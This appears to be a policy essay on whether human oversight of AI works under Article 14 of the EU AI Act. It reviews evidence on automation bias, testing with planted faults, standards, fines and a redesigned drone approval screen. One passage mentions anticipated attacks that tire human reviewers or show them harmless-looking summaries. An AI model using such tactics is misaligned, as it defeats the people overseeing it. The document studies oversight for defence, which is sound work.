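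Compared with working without AI, participants were 53 to 67 per cent better at telling emergencies from other cases when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100 per cent would mean they could no longer tell the two apart, so at worst they were more concerned about the patients who were in less danger.

The nurses were free to reject the AI's predictions and could see the patient's vital signs and lab results on the screen. Yet they did not correct the AI in some cases that it struggled with and they found easy on their own. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the explanatory notes had very little influence compared with the red bar that displayed the prediction. Participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, so they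 had no reason to disagree with it. The researchers do not attribute this to laziness.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for difficult questions on which the AI had low confidence. In that study, 77 per cent of people adopted the AI's suggestion when it was right, and 61 per cent did when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the correct answer only 28.9 per cent of the time. A drone overseer whose "reject" button triggers a safe landing would not have to find the correct answer after rejecting a wrong one.

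The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between the job or loan applicants in 12 pairs. A third decided alone, a third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

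The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the discriminatory AI led them to discriminate against women.

Participants often overrode the AI, however. Even when it rated one applicant much more highly than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, since the researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and they weren't especially likely to do so when it discriminated, so a regulator can't treat a high refusal rate as proof of good oversight.

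### Green's critique and the evidence since

These results fit an older argument. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. He found that most research suggested people could not do what the policies required, and that the policies therefore made faulty algorithms look safe while shifting accountability from agency heads to frontline staff.

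Green's evidence includes errors in both directions. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in detention. Telling overseers to override more often doesn't help if they choose the wrong cases. In a more encouraging example that Green cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

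Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 on Hedges' g, which measures a difference in standard deviations, though it still did better than people working alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the result depended mainly on whether the people or the AI did better alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 when the people were better and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

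*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect either way in its studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to think the problem was fading. The newest evidence is less hopeful. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to review 420 papers on generative AI, and found that people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

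Both analyses cover many kinds of cooperation, including joint writing, so they don't measure oversight specifically. They also report average performance, whereas an overseer may be there to prevent one rare disaster. But they undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system makes it better.

### Why errors slip through

Automation bias affects experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

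In that experiment, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, but a real overseer may see one error in several hundred outputs and have little reason to expect another. Better software can make overseers even less alert. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with higher-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

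Frequent requests also wear people down, and they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Attackers could exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

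Time pressure and workload cause errors even without AI. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements before the court grants a debt collector judgment against someone who hasn't responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 of these judgments, in which law students spent 14 minutes on each case. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether, and 32 per cent had errors that the debt collector should have corrected first.

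Making an output hard to check has much the same effect as setting a short deadline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify independently. A drone overseer with seven seconds and no live picture of the landing site faces both a short deadline and a difficult check.

Finally, disagreeing with the AI can conflict with an employer's interests or hurt the overseer's career. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding should not harm an employee's career when the employer measures staff by how many cases they complete.

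### Is it enough to make overseers aware of the bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier question whether Article 14 does enough by asking for awareness of automation bias without requiring its prevention, and the experiments support their doubt. According to Green, the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output. The Joint Research Centre's warning didn't make overseers any less likely to follow the discriminatory system, though it was about a flaw in the AI rather than the overseers' own tendencies.

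Laux and Ruschemeier point out that some measures can also reduce automation bias without raising awareness of it. If a parcel company halves the number of drones each person watches, its overseers may check proposals more carefully without becoming more aware of the bias. A duty limited to awareness would not require that change.

Laux and Ruschemeier judge oversight by whether it works, so they suggest that biased decisions could themselves be evidence that the provider or deployer has failed. But proving bias requires knowing what the right decision would have been. In their hiring example, a provider defines fairness as selecting candidates from every group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The software selects 30 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men, so the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer who accepts this may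 have trusted the software too much, or may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the selection was fair under discrimination law. Drone landings are easier to judge because someone can inspect the site afterwards and see whether it was full of people.

Legislators may have required only awareness of automation bias because psychologists are still uncertain about its causes and remedies. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to the current state of research, so that the duty can develop with the evidence. This seems sensible, since a provider could comply with a duty to use measures that have reduced the bias in tests, even though nobody could eliminate it.

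They also identify a gap that no interpretation of Article 14 can close. Some systems listed in Annex III are not classed as high-risk because they supposedly only support a human assessment. Article 14 doesn't apply to these systems, even though automation bias can give them much more influence than their providers intended.

### When does oversight prevent more harm than it causes?

An overseer who refused everything would catch every error but would be useless, because they would also reject all the correct output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says a test must measure catching errors "together with leaving correct output alone".

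Take an example with invented numbers. A system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The overseer stops 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 2 per cent of the right ones:

- Errors prevented: 60 per cent of 50, or 30.
- Good outputs blocked: 2 per cent of 9,950, or 199.

Let E be the harm from an error and R the harm from a wrongful refusal. Oversight reduces total harm if 30E is greater than 199R, that is, if an error does more than about 6.6 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. The overseer rarely refuses a right output, but still blocks many of them because right outputs outnumber wrong ones 199 to 1.

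The break-even point changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Errors prevented | Good outputs blocked | An error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 199 | 6.6 wrongful refusals |
| The overseer stops only 13.6% of wrong outputs | About 7 | 199 | 29 wrongful refusals |
| Only 5 outputs are wrong | 3 | About 200 | 67 wrongful refusals |
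| The overseer blocks only 0.5% of right outputs | 30 | About 50 | 1.7 wrongful refusals |

The second row uses the catch rate from Anthropic's trial. In the third row, the software has improved, so an overseer who works just as carefully as before is ten times harder to justify. Judging by the last row, avoiding needless refusals can matter as much as catching more errors.

Reviewing also takes time. If checking one output is a hundredth as bad as wrongly refusing one, 10,000 checks add the equivalent of 100 wrongful refusals, and the break-even point in the original example rises from 6.6 to about 10.

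The harm from wrongly refusing a delivery drone's landing depends largely on what the drone does after a refusal. If "reject" sends it to a clear field, a wrongful refusal means a late parcel, while a bad landing could kill someone. Oversight would then be worthwhile even if the overseer caught very few bad landings. If "reject" leads to a crash, each wrongful refusal destroys a drone and may hurt someone, and refusing a bad landing may save nobody. An overseer with the error rates in the example would make that system more dangerous.

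The example also helps explain why overseers hesitate to refuse. Of the overseer's 229 refusals, 199 are mistakes, so a manager who reviewed them would find 87 per cent wrong. The manager might reasonably conclude that the overseer was too cautious, even if the 30 correct refusals had saved several lives.

### When review works better

People review well when they have solid evidence to check against. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant for the Los Angeles court that supports each recommendation with quotations and tables from the case file. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster than those without it. They gained most on requirements that involved searching through long documents.

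The trial compared assisted people with unassisted people, so it is better evidence that AI can help a reviewer than that a reviewer can correct an AI. The contrast with the nursing study, where the notes hardly helped, is still useful. A reviewer can use a quotation from a contract to settle whether the contract is in the file, but can't tell from a highlighted heart rate whether a patient is in danger. The students also had more time than court staff do.

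Overseers are also more useful if they have information that the system lacks. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions operators who took over from autonomous cars heading into danger and British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But the same article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

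Splitting up the work may help too. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that this doesn't establish cause and effect. For example, a drone overseer could check the landing site for people while the software dealt with wind and battery charge.

People sometimes trust AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz questions with AI advice failed to adopt correct advice more often than they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team ignored correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time. The teams had guessed before they considered the advice, which may have protected them from bad suggestions but also made them stubborn.

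### What is oversight worth if it catches few errors?

A low catch rate matters less when the same fault recurs. Suppose a drone's software regularly mistakes playgrounds for empty fields, and each overseer has a 13.6 per cent chance of noticing. If ten overseers meet the fault independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 77 per cent, though it is lower if they tend to miss it for the same reasons. The company could then ground the drones and have the software corrected, but only if someone investigates refusals, which takes patience when most of them are mistaken.

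Oversight can also have value for the people affected. *Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness in the AI Act, treats fairness as including accountability and empathy. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their case and answer for the decision, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. This argument is much weaker when the main concern is physical safety, as it is for a pedestrian underneath a drone.

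Oversight might also prevent errors, because a drone maker that expects overseers to notice and report bad landings has a reason to test its software more thoroughly. This is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it. Green expects nearly the opposite, that agencies adopt flawed systems more readily because a human is there to reassure the public and take the blame. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who bears the consequences of a missed error. The drone maker has a reason to listen to the overseers if it bears them, but can leave the software as it is if the overseer takes the blame.

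## How could real oversight be designed, tested and enforced?

Designers can make oversight real by letting the overseer refuse and ensuring that refusing leads to a safe result. Testers can measure oversight by planting faults and counting how many the overseer catches. But nobody has set a pass mark for such a test, and the European standard on human oversight is still a draft. Authorities can't fine anyone for breaching Article 14 of the AI Act before 2 December 2027.

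### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. With a checklist, an auditor turns Article 14 into items to tick, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Such an audit is cheap to run, but a screen whose "reject" button leads to a crash could pass. An auditor could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as the overseer's skills or the longest acceptable shift.

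In an empirical test, overseers watch the system for a set time while researchers measure whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Researchers can also compare several designs. Such tests measure effectiveness directly, but they require people trained in user studies, and results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

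Neither method gives a clear pass mark. A checklist can show that a measure exists but not that it works. An experiment might show that overseers catch 60 per cent of bad landings, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether that is enough. In tests involving discrimination, testers may disagree about which outputs were wrong, because some definitions of fairness conflict. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always claim afterwards that its own was the best possible.

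They suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. For approval-only roles, one extra checklist question would expose the worst designs with little effort: what does the system do after the overseer refuses, and is that safer than what it proposed?

Setting the missing pass mark takes more than research. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The seminar's working group on law concluded that legal criteria alone can't determine whether oversight is effective, and that any threshold requires a value judgement. A drone maker could at least choose its threshold before the test and explain it in its risk assessment, which would make it harder to call a poor result good enough afterwards.

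### A test for the drone's screen

A useful test of the seven-second screen would put the parcel company's own overseers in a simulator for normal-length shifts. Most of the drone's proposals would be good, but the testers would plant some faults, such as a landing site with children on it or a filter that had greyed out the only safe action. Refusing a proposal would have to work the same way in the simulator as in real flights, or the test would measure a different system.

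The testers would record four things:

- **Detections:** the share of planted faults that overseers refuse.
- **Wrongful refusals:** the share of good proposals that they refuse.
- **Time to act:** how long a correct refusal takes. Some sessions should have no time limit, because if people who spot the fault typically need nine seconds, seven is too few.
- **Harm with and without the overseer:** whether the flights end more safely than if the drone had flown alone. The Dagstuhl working group on evaluation also proposed comparing performance with and without oversight.

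Evaluators have to consider an overseer's detections and wrongful refusals together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose using signal detection theory for this in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory distinguishes between people's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones (sensitivity) and their willingness to refuse outputs (response bias). The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate, F is the rate of wrongful refusals, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve.

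An overseer who refuses 60 per cent of bad landings and 2 per cent of good ones has a d′ of 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3. If the same person became more willing to refuse without getting better at judging landings, they might refuse 10 per cent of the good ones and, on the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, about 85 per cent of the bad ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the drone does after a refusal.

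A convincing test needs many faults. To show at the usual 95 per cent confidence level that they catch more than 90 per cent of bad landings, overseers would have to catch 29 in a row. People who catch exactly 90 per cent would do that only about 4.7 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹). If one proposal in 100 is bad, the test needs about 2,900 proposals, and more if anyone misses a bad one. Planting faults more often shortens the test but keeps people unusually alert, so they will do better than they would in real use. The maker could use a short test with many faults to compare screens, and a long one with few faults to see whether people stay attentive.

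### What AESIA recommends

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, similarly suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode that produces wrong outputs on purpose. Deployers would use it before release and in training to see whether staff notice the errors. The suggestion appears in a non-binding guide to Article 14 that came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox (AESIA, 2025). AESIA wants the mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. This restriction is sensible for insulin pumps and drones, but it means that overseers may know they are being tested.

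Both of the guide's example exercises require the overseer to correct the system's output, which someone with only "approve" and "reject" buttons couldn't do. In one, the system proposes the wrong insulin dose, and the doctor has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the correct dose. In the other, an official does the same with the amount of a welfare payment.

AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It is wary of letting the system act and having a person review the action later, because some harm is hard to reverse. Whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, AESIA wants a way to deactivate the system immediately, a plan for restoring the service afterwards, and a record of both what the system proposed or did and what the person finally did.

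The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that providers and deployers could prepare. The list includes a manual for the forced-error mode but not the results of using it, so a company could prepare every document without showing that its overseers had ever caught a planted error.

### The European standards

AESIA refers to a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, that was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have since split it into three parts. Part 1 covers only logging, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft sent out for comment that May. Part 2 covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Part 3 covers human oversight, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for comment until 7 October 2026.

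The logging draft covers events that help people analyse hazardous situations, may indicate a substantial change to the system, or help deployers monitor it. For remote biometric identification, it also covers the people who review a match. Part 3 is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and DIN describes it as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to settle how many seconds a drone overseer needs or whether an employer may punish refusals.

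CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that AI standards can skip the usual formal vote if the comment stage ends positively, so the final text could arrive quickly. The two bodies would then deal with the comments in the next version, which means a weakness that critics of Part 3 have already pointed out could remain in the first edition. Even after a standard is published, providers who follow it are presumed to comply only once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

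### Designs that could rescue an approval role

**A safe default** helps an approval-only overseer the most, and it should apply both after a refusal and when nobody answers. A Dagstuhl working group considered a person remotely overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars. One of its main questions was whether a safe state exists for the vehicle and whether the overseer can always enforce it. For a delivery drone, the answer changes during the flight, so the maker has to keep enough battery in reserve for the drone to reach safe ground. This reserve shortens the drone's range and makes more parcels late.

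**A free override** offered alongside the recommended action lets the overseer choose the right option even if a filter has removed it. It also lets the overseer make mistakes, as participants who had a choice did in the drone experiment.

Suppose an override lets overseers correct 30 per cent of bad proposals but leads them to spoil 1 per cent of good ones. If accepting a bad proposal and spoiling a good one do equal harm, the override is worth having only when more than about 3 per cent of proposals are bad. A maker whose software is more reliable than that could require a second button press to override, so that people do so only when they have a reason.

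**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** could reduce automation bias, because the overseer would have their own judgment to compare with the proposal. The overseer has no time to assess six actions fully, but could first view the landing site on screen and judge whether anyone is on it. This takes a few seconds, and people may stick to a wrong first answer, as some quiz teams did when they guessed before considering an AI's advice.

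**A record of the decision** should include the circumstances in which the overseer made it, as well as the choice itself. Phiri (2026), *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, gives the example of a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show six months later what the doctor saw, how confident the system was, which version was running and whether intervention was still possible. Royce Priem replied that nobody can reconstruct what was on the screen, or whether the action was still reversible, unless the system recorded it at the time.

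The drone's log should therefore store the picture, the proposal, the remaining battery and what "reject" would have done at that moment. After a crash, investigators could tell a careless approval from a pseudo-choice. Automatic recording takes none of the overseer's time, but it puts staff under closer surveillance. If the company also asks for written reasons, it should request them for a sample of approvals as well as for refusals.

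**A second layer of review** looks for patterns that can't be seen in a single decision. The Dagstuhl group on recruitment software distinguished reviewing individual matches from monitoring the system's overall performance, since discrimination may show up only across many cases. At the parcel company, a safety team could check whether the drones keep choosing playgrounds. The team should be separate from the people who have to keep deliveries on schedule.

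Random checks of approved landings would find few bad ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 proposed landings are bad, and overseers mistakenly approve 20 of them. If the safety team reviewed a random 5 per cent of approved landings, almost 500 in all, it would find one bad landing on average. It would probably find more by concentrating on approvals made within a second and on sites near schools. *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide to Article 14, accepts automation for collecting such figures but says that people must still interpret them, decide and intervene.

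### Limits set in advance

Some systems act too quickly or too often for anyone to check each action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that a person set limits before an AI agent starts, afterwards inspect what it did, and revise the limits for next time. Its main example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. There is a good reason for each meeting the secretary declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students whom its user is supposed to supervise. Someone approving each refusal separately might never have noticed the problem.

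The limits have four kinds of content, which would apply to a delivery drone roughly as follows:

| Content | Example for the drone |
|---|---|
| Purposes and their priority | Deliver the parcel, but put people's safety first |
| What the system may and may not do | Land only at sites on an approved map |
| Considerations for cases the rules don't settle | Accept damage to the drone to avoid risk to bystanders |
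| When to hand over to a person | The camera can't see the ground, or the battery reserve is low |

Developers also have to make the system follow its limits. They can train it to do so, build restrictions into its software, or add outside controls such as a separate monitor that triggers a handover. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, accept that real-time oversight of highly autonomous systems "may be infeasible" and treat such guardrails as a subject for further research.

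*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that its approach is compatible with Article 14. It says people can monitor the system by checking its record against the limits, and can interpret its behaviour because the limits state reasons. They can override or stop it by changing the limits and through the outside controls. The argument leaves out automation bias, which could affect someone who reads months of clean logs as easily as someone who approves landings.

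Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to override the output "in any particular situation". Limits set in advance are probably not enough by themselves, because changing them for future flights does not affect a landing already under way. The paper treats them as an addition to real-time intervention, and that combination could satisfy even the demanding reading of Article 14, provided the drone hands over control in time and the stop control works. For a decision that takes a fraction of a second, such as swerving around a bird, the limits may be the only human contribution. A provider would then have to rely on the words "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14.

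The parcel company also faces some legal risk. Setting the limits would normally be its job as deployer, but if it changes them so much that it substantially modifies the system, it could take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The threshold for a substantial modification is unclear.

The paper concedes that limits and inspection records can create the appearance of control without actual control. It also says that current AI agents probably don't meet its conditions, and concludes that companies should postpone high-risk uses until the agents do. This conclusion is strict, but it follows from treating effective oversight as a legal requirement.

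### Who checks, and what are the fines?

For most Annex III systems, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale, and its technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 requires. For products in Section A of Annex I, compliance is assessed as part of the assessment under the product's own safety law, sometimes by an outside body. Once a system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to these authorities.

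Article 99 caps fines for breaching most provider and deployer duties, including those on oversight, at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is whichever is lower. A parcel company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

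The authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was negligent and what the company did to limit the harm. A drone maker that had planted faults as a test, found a weakness and fixed it would have a much better defence than one that had only completed the paperwork. But a maker that found the weakness and left it would have produced evidence against itself, which may discourage some companies from testing. An authority could counter this by requiring test results from every company.

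The flight screens of ordinary delivery drones aren't subject to these fines, because Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to them directly. But an aviation authority can refuse or revoke permission to fly, which might hurt a parcel company more than a fine.

Fines don't compensate a pedestrian injured by a drone. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the EU's new product liability rules, which let courts presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A good decision record would help the court whether or not it makes such a presumption.

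### How large must a contractual penalty be?

Contracts could also enforce oversight. A customer can't tell from a system's output whether its supplier employs people who would catch the AI's mistakes. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Andreas Bauer models a supplier that vouches for its human oversight by promising to pay if that oversight fails. Bauer examines how large a payment courts will enforce, and worries mainly that it may be too small.

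Suppose a parcel company hires a firm to watch its drones. A missed fault costs €10,000, but the company can prove the failure only half the time. To be fully compensated on average, it needs a contract that pays €20,000 when it can prove the failure. If courts enforce no more than the actual loss, the company recovers at most half its losses on average, and in the model a firm's promise to pay no longer distinguishes firms with capable overseers from firms without them.

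The smallest multiple of the loss that works is 1/(p(1 − s)), where p is the chance of proving a failure and s is how far the reviewer and the AI share errors because both rely on the same model. With p at 0.85 and s at 0.4, the multiple is about 1.96.

Bauer then makes the courts' limit depend on the market. Since 2015, English courts have struck down a contractual penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. The model assumes that a court would accept human oversight capability as such an interest, but only where promises of that kind could actually distinguish good suppliers at the multiple the market expects. The next expected multiple is then:

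m′ = 1 + λF(m)

In this formula, m is the multiple the market expects now, F(m) is the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough, and λ is the extra amount courts allow when they accept the interest. For England, Bauer sets λ at 3, because courts there upheld a default interest rate four times the normal one.

If the market expects a multiple of 2, that is large enough in about 46 per cent of Bauer's cases, and the next expectation is 1 + 3 × 0.46, or about 2.4. If the market expects 1.6, that is large enough in only about 8 per cent, and the expectation falls to about 1.2. Expectations that start above 1.77 rise to 4, while those that start below it fall to 1, where no promise can give assurance of oversight. In the United States and Austria, λ is so low that expectations always fall to 1.

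Insurance matters because a supplier can't credibly promise more than it can pay. In one of Bauer's scenarios, insurers withdraw and suppliers can cover only 1.5 times the loss. Expectations fall below the dividing line within three periods and stay low even after the insurance returns. A shorter interruption has no lasting effect.

A computer has checked the core logical steps, but the conclusions depend on the assumptions about courts. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised oversight capability as a legitimate interest, and accepts that one contrary ruling could refute the model for a country. The English figure comes from a single line of cases about a loan, and the other numbers are calibrated for work such as auditing and radiology. Suppliers might also avoid penalty law by writing the payment as a price adjustment. A low limit would then cost them at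 most the redrafting.

Even without the rest of the model, better decision records make a failure easier to prove, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. The contract also has to penalise the monitoring firm for missed faults, which gives the firm a reason to employ alert overseers. Penalties for late parcels would instead give it a reason to discourage refusals.

### The drone's screen, redesigned

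A redesigned screen could keep the single recommendation and still give the overseer real control. In the table, the half-second for extra options is roughly the time difference between the one-option and two-option groups on the first flight of the drone experiment. The other times are illustrative.

| Change | What it gives the overseer | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Mark emergency landing sites before take-off | Time to choose carefully | A few minutes for each new route, and the map can go out of date |
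| Hand over one minute earlier | Time to look before deciding | About 3 per cent of the range of a drone that can fly for 30 minutes, and some unnecessary alarms |
| Keep the video on and ask "Is anyone there?" before showing the proposal | An independent view of the site | About three seconds, and some wrong first answers that people stick to |
| Send the drone to a marked site after "reject" or no answer | A refusal that works, even if they are distracted | More diversions and late parcels |
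| Explain each greyed-out action and let the overseer unlock it | A way around a faulty filter | About half a second, and some good landings spoiled |
| Add a "land safely" button that works throughout the flight | A way to intervene when the drone hasn't asked for help | Some unnecessary landings |
| Record the screen and the available outcomes automatically | Protection from unfair blame | No time, but more surveillance at work |
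| Have a separate team review patterns every week | Corrections to faults that keep recurring | Staff time, and no help on the first bad flight |

On a typical emergency flight, the drone detects rising wind while it can still reach two marked sites. The overseer sees the nearer one on video and reports that someone is walking a dog there. The software has not detected the dog and still recommends landing there. The overseer presses "reject", and the drone flies to the other site. The overseer has still only refused a proposal, but this time doing so has prevented an accident.

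If a motor fails and the drone has to land within seconds, the software should choose a site within the limits the overseer set before take-off. The screen should show what the drone is doing without asking for an approval that can't change anything. The log would then record that the software made the decision, and investigators would have less reason to blame the overseer.

The changes could also interfere with one another. Extra questions and explanations might distract overseers from the video, and overseers might check less carefully once they know that a safety team reviews their decisions. The maker should therefore test the old and new screens with the same planted faults before switching. If overseers catch no more bad landings with the new screen, the maker should remove the parts that only slow them down, but keep the safe default.
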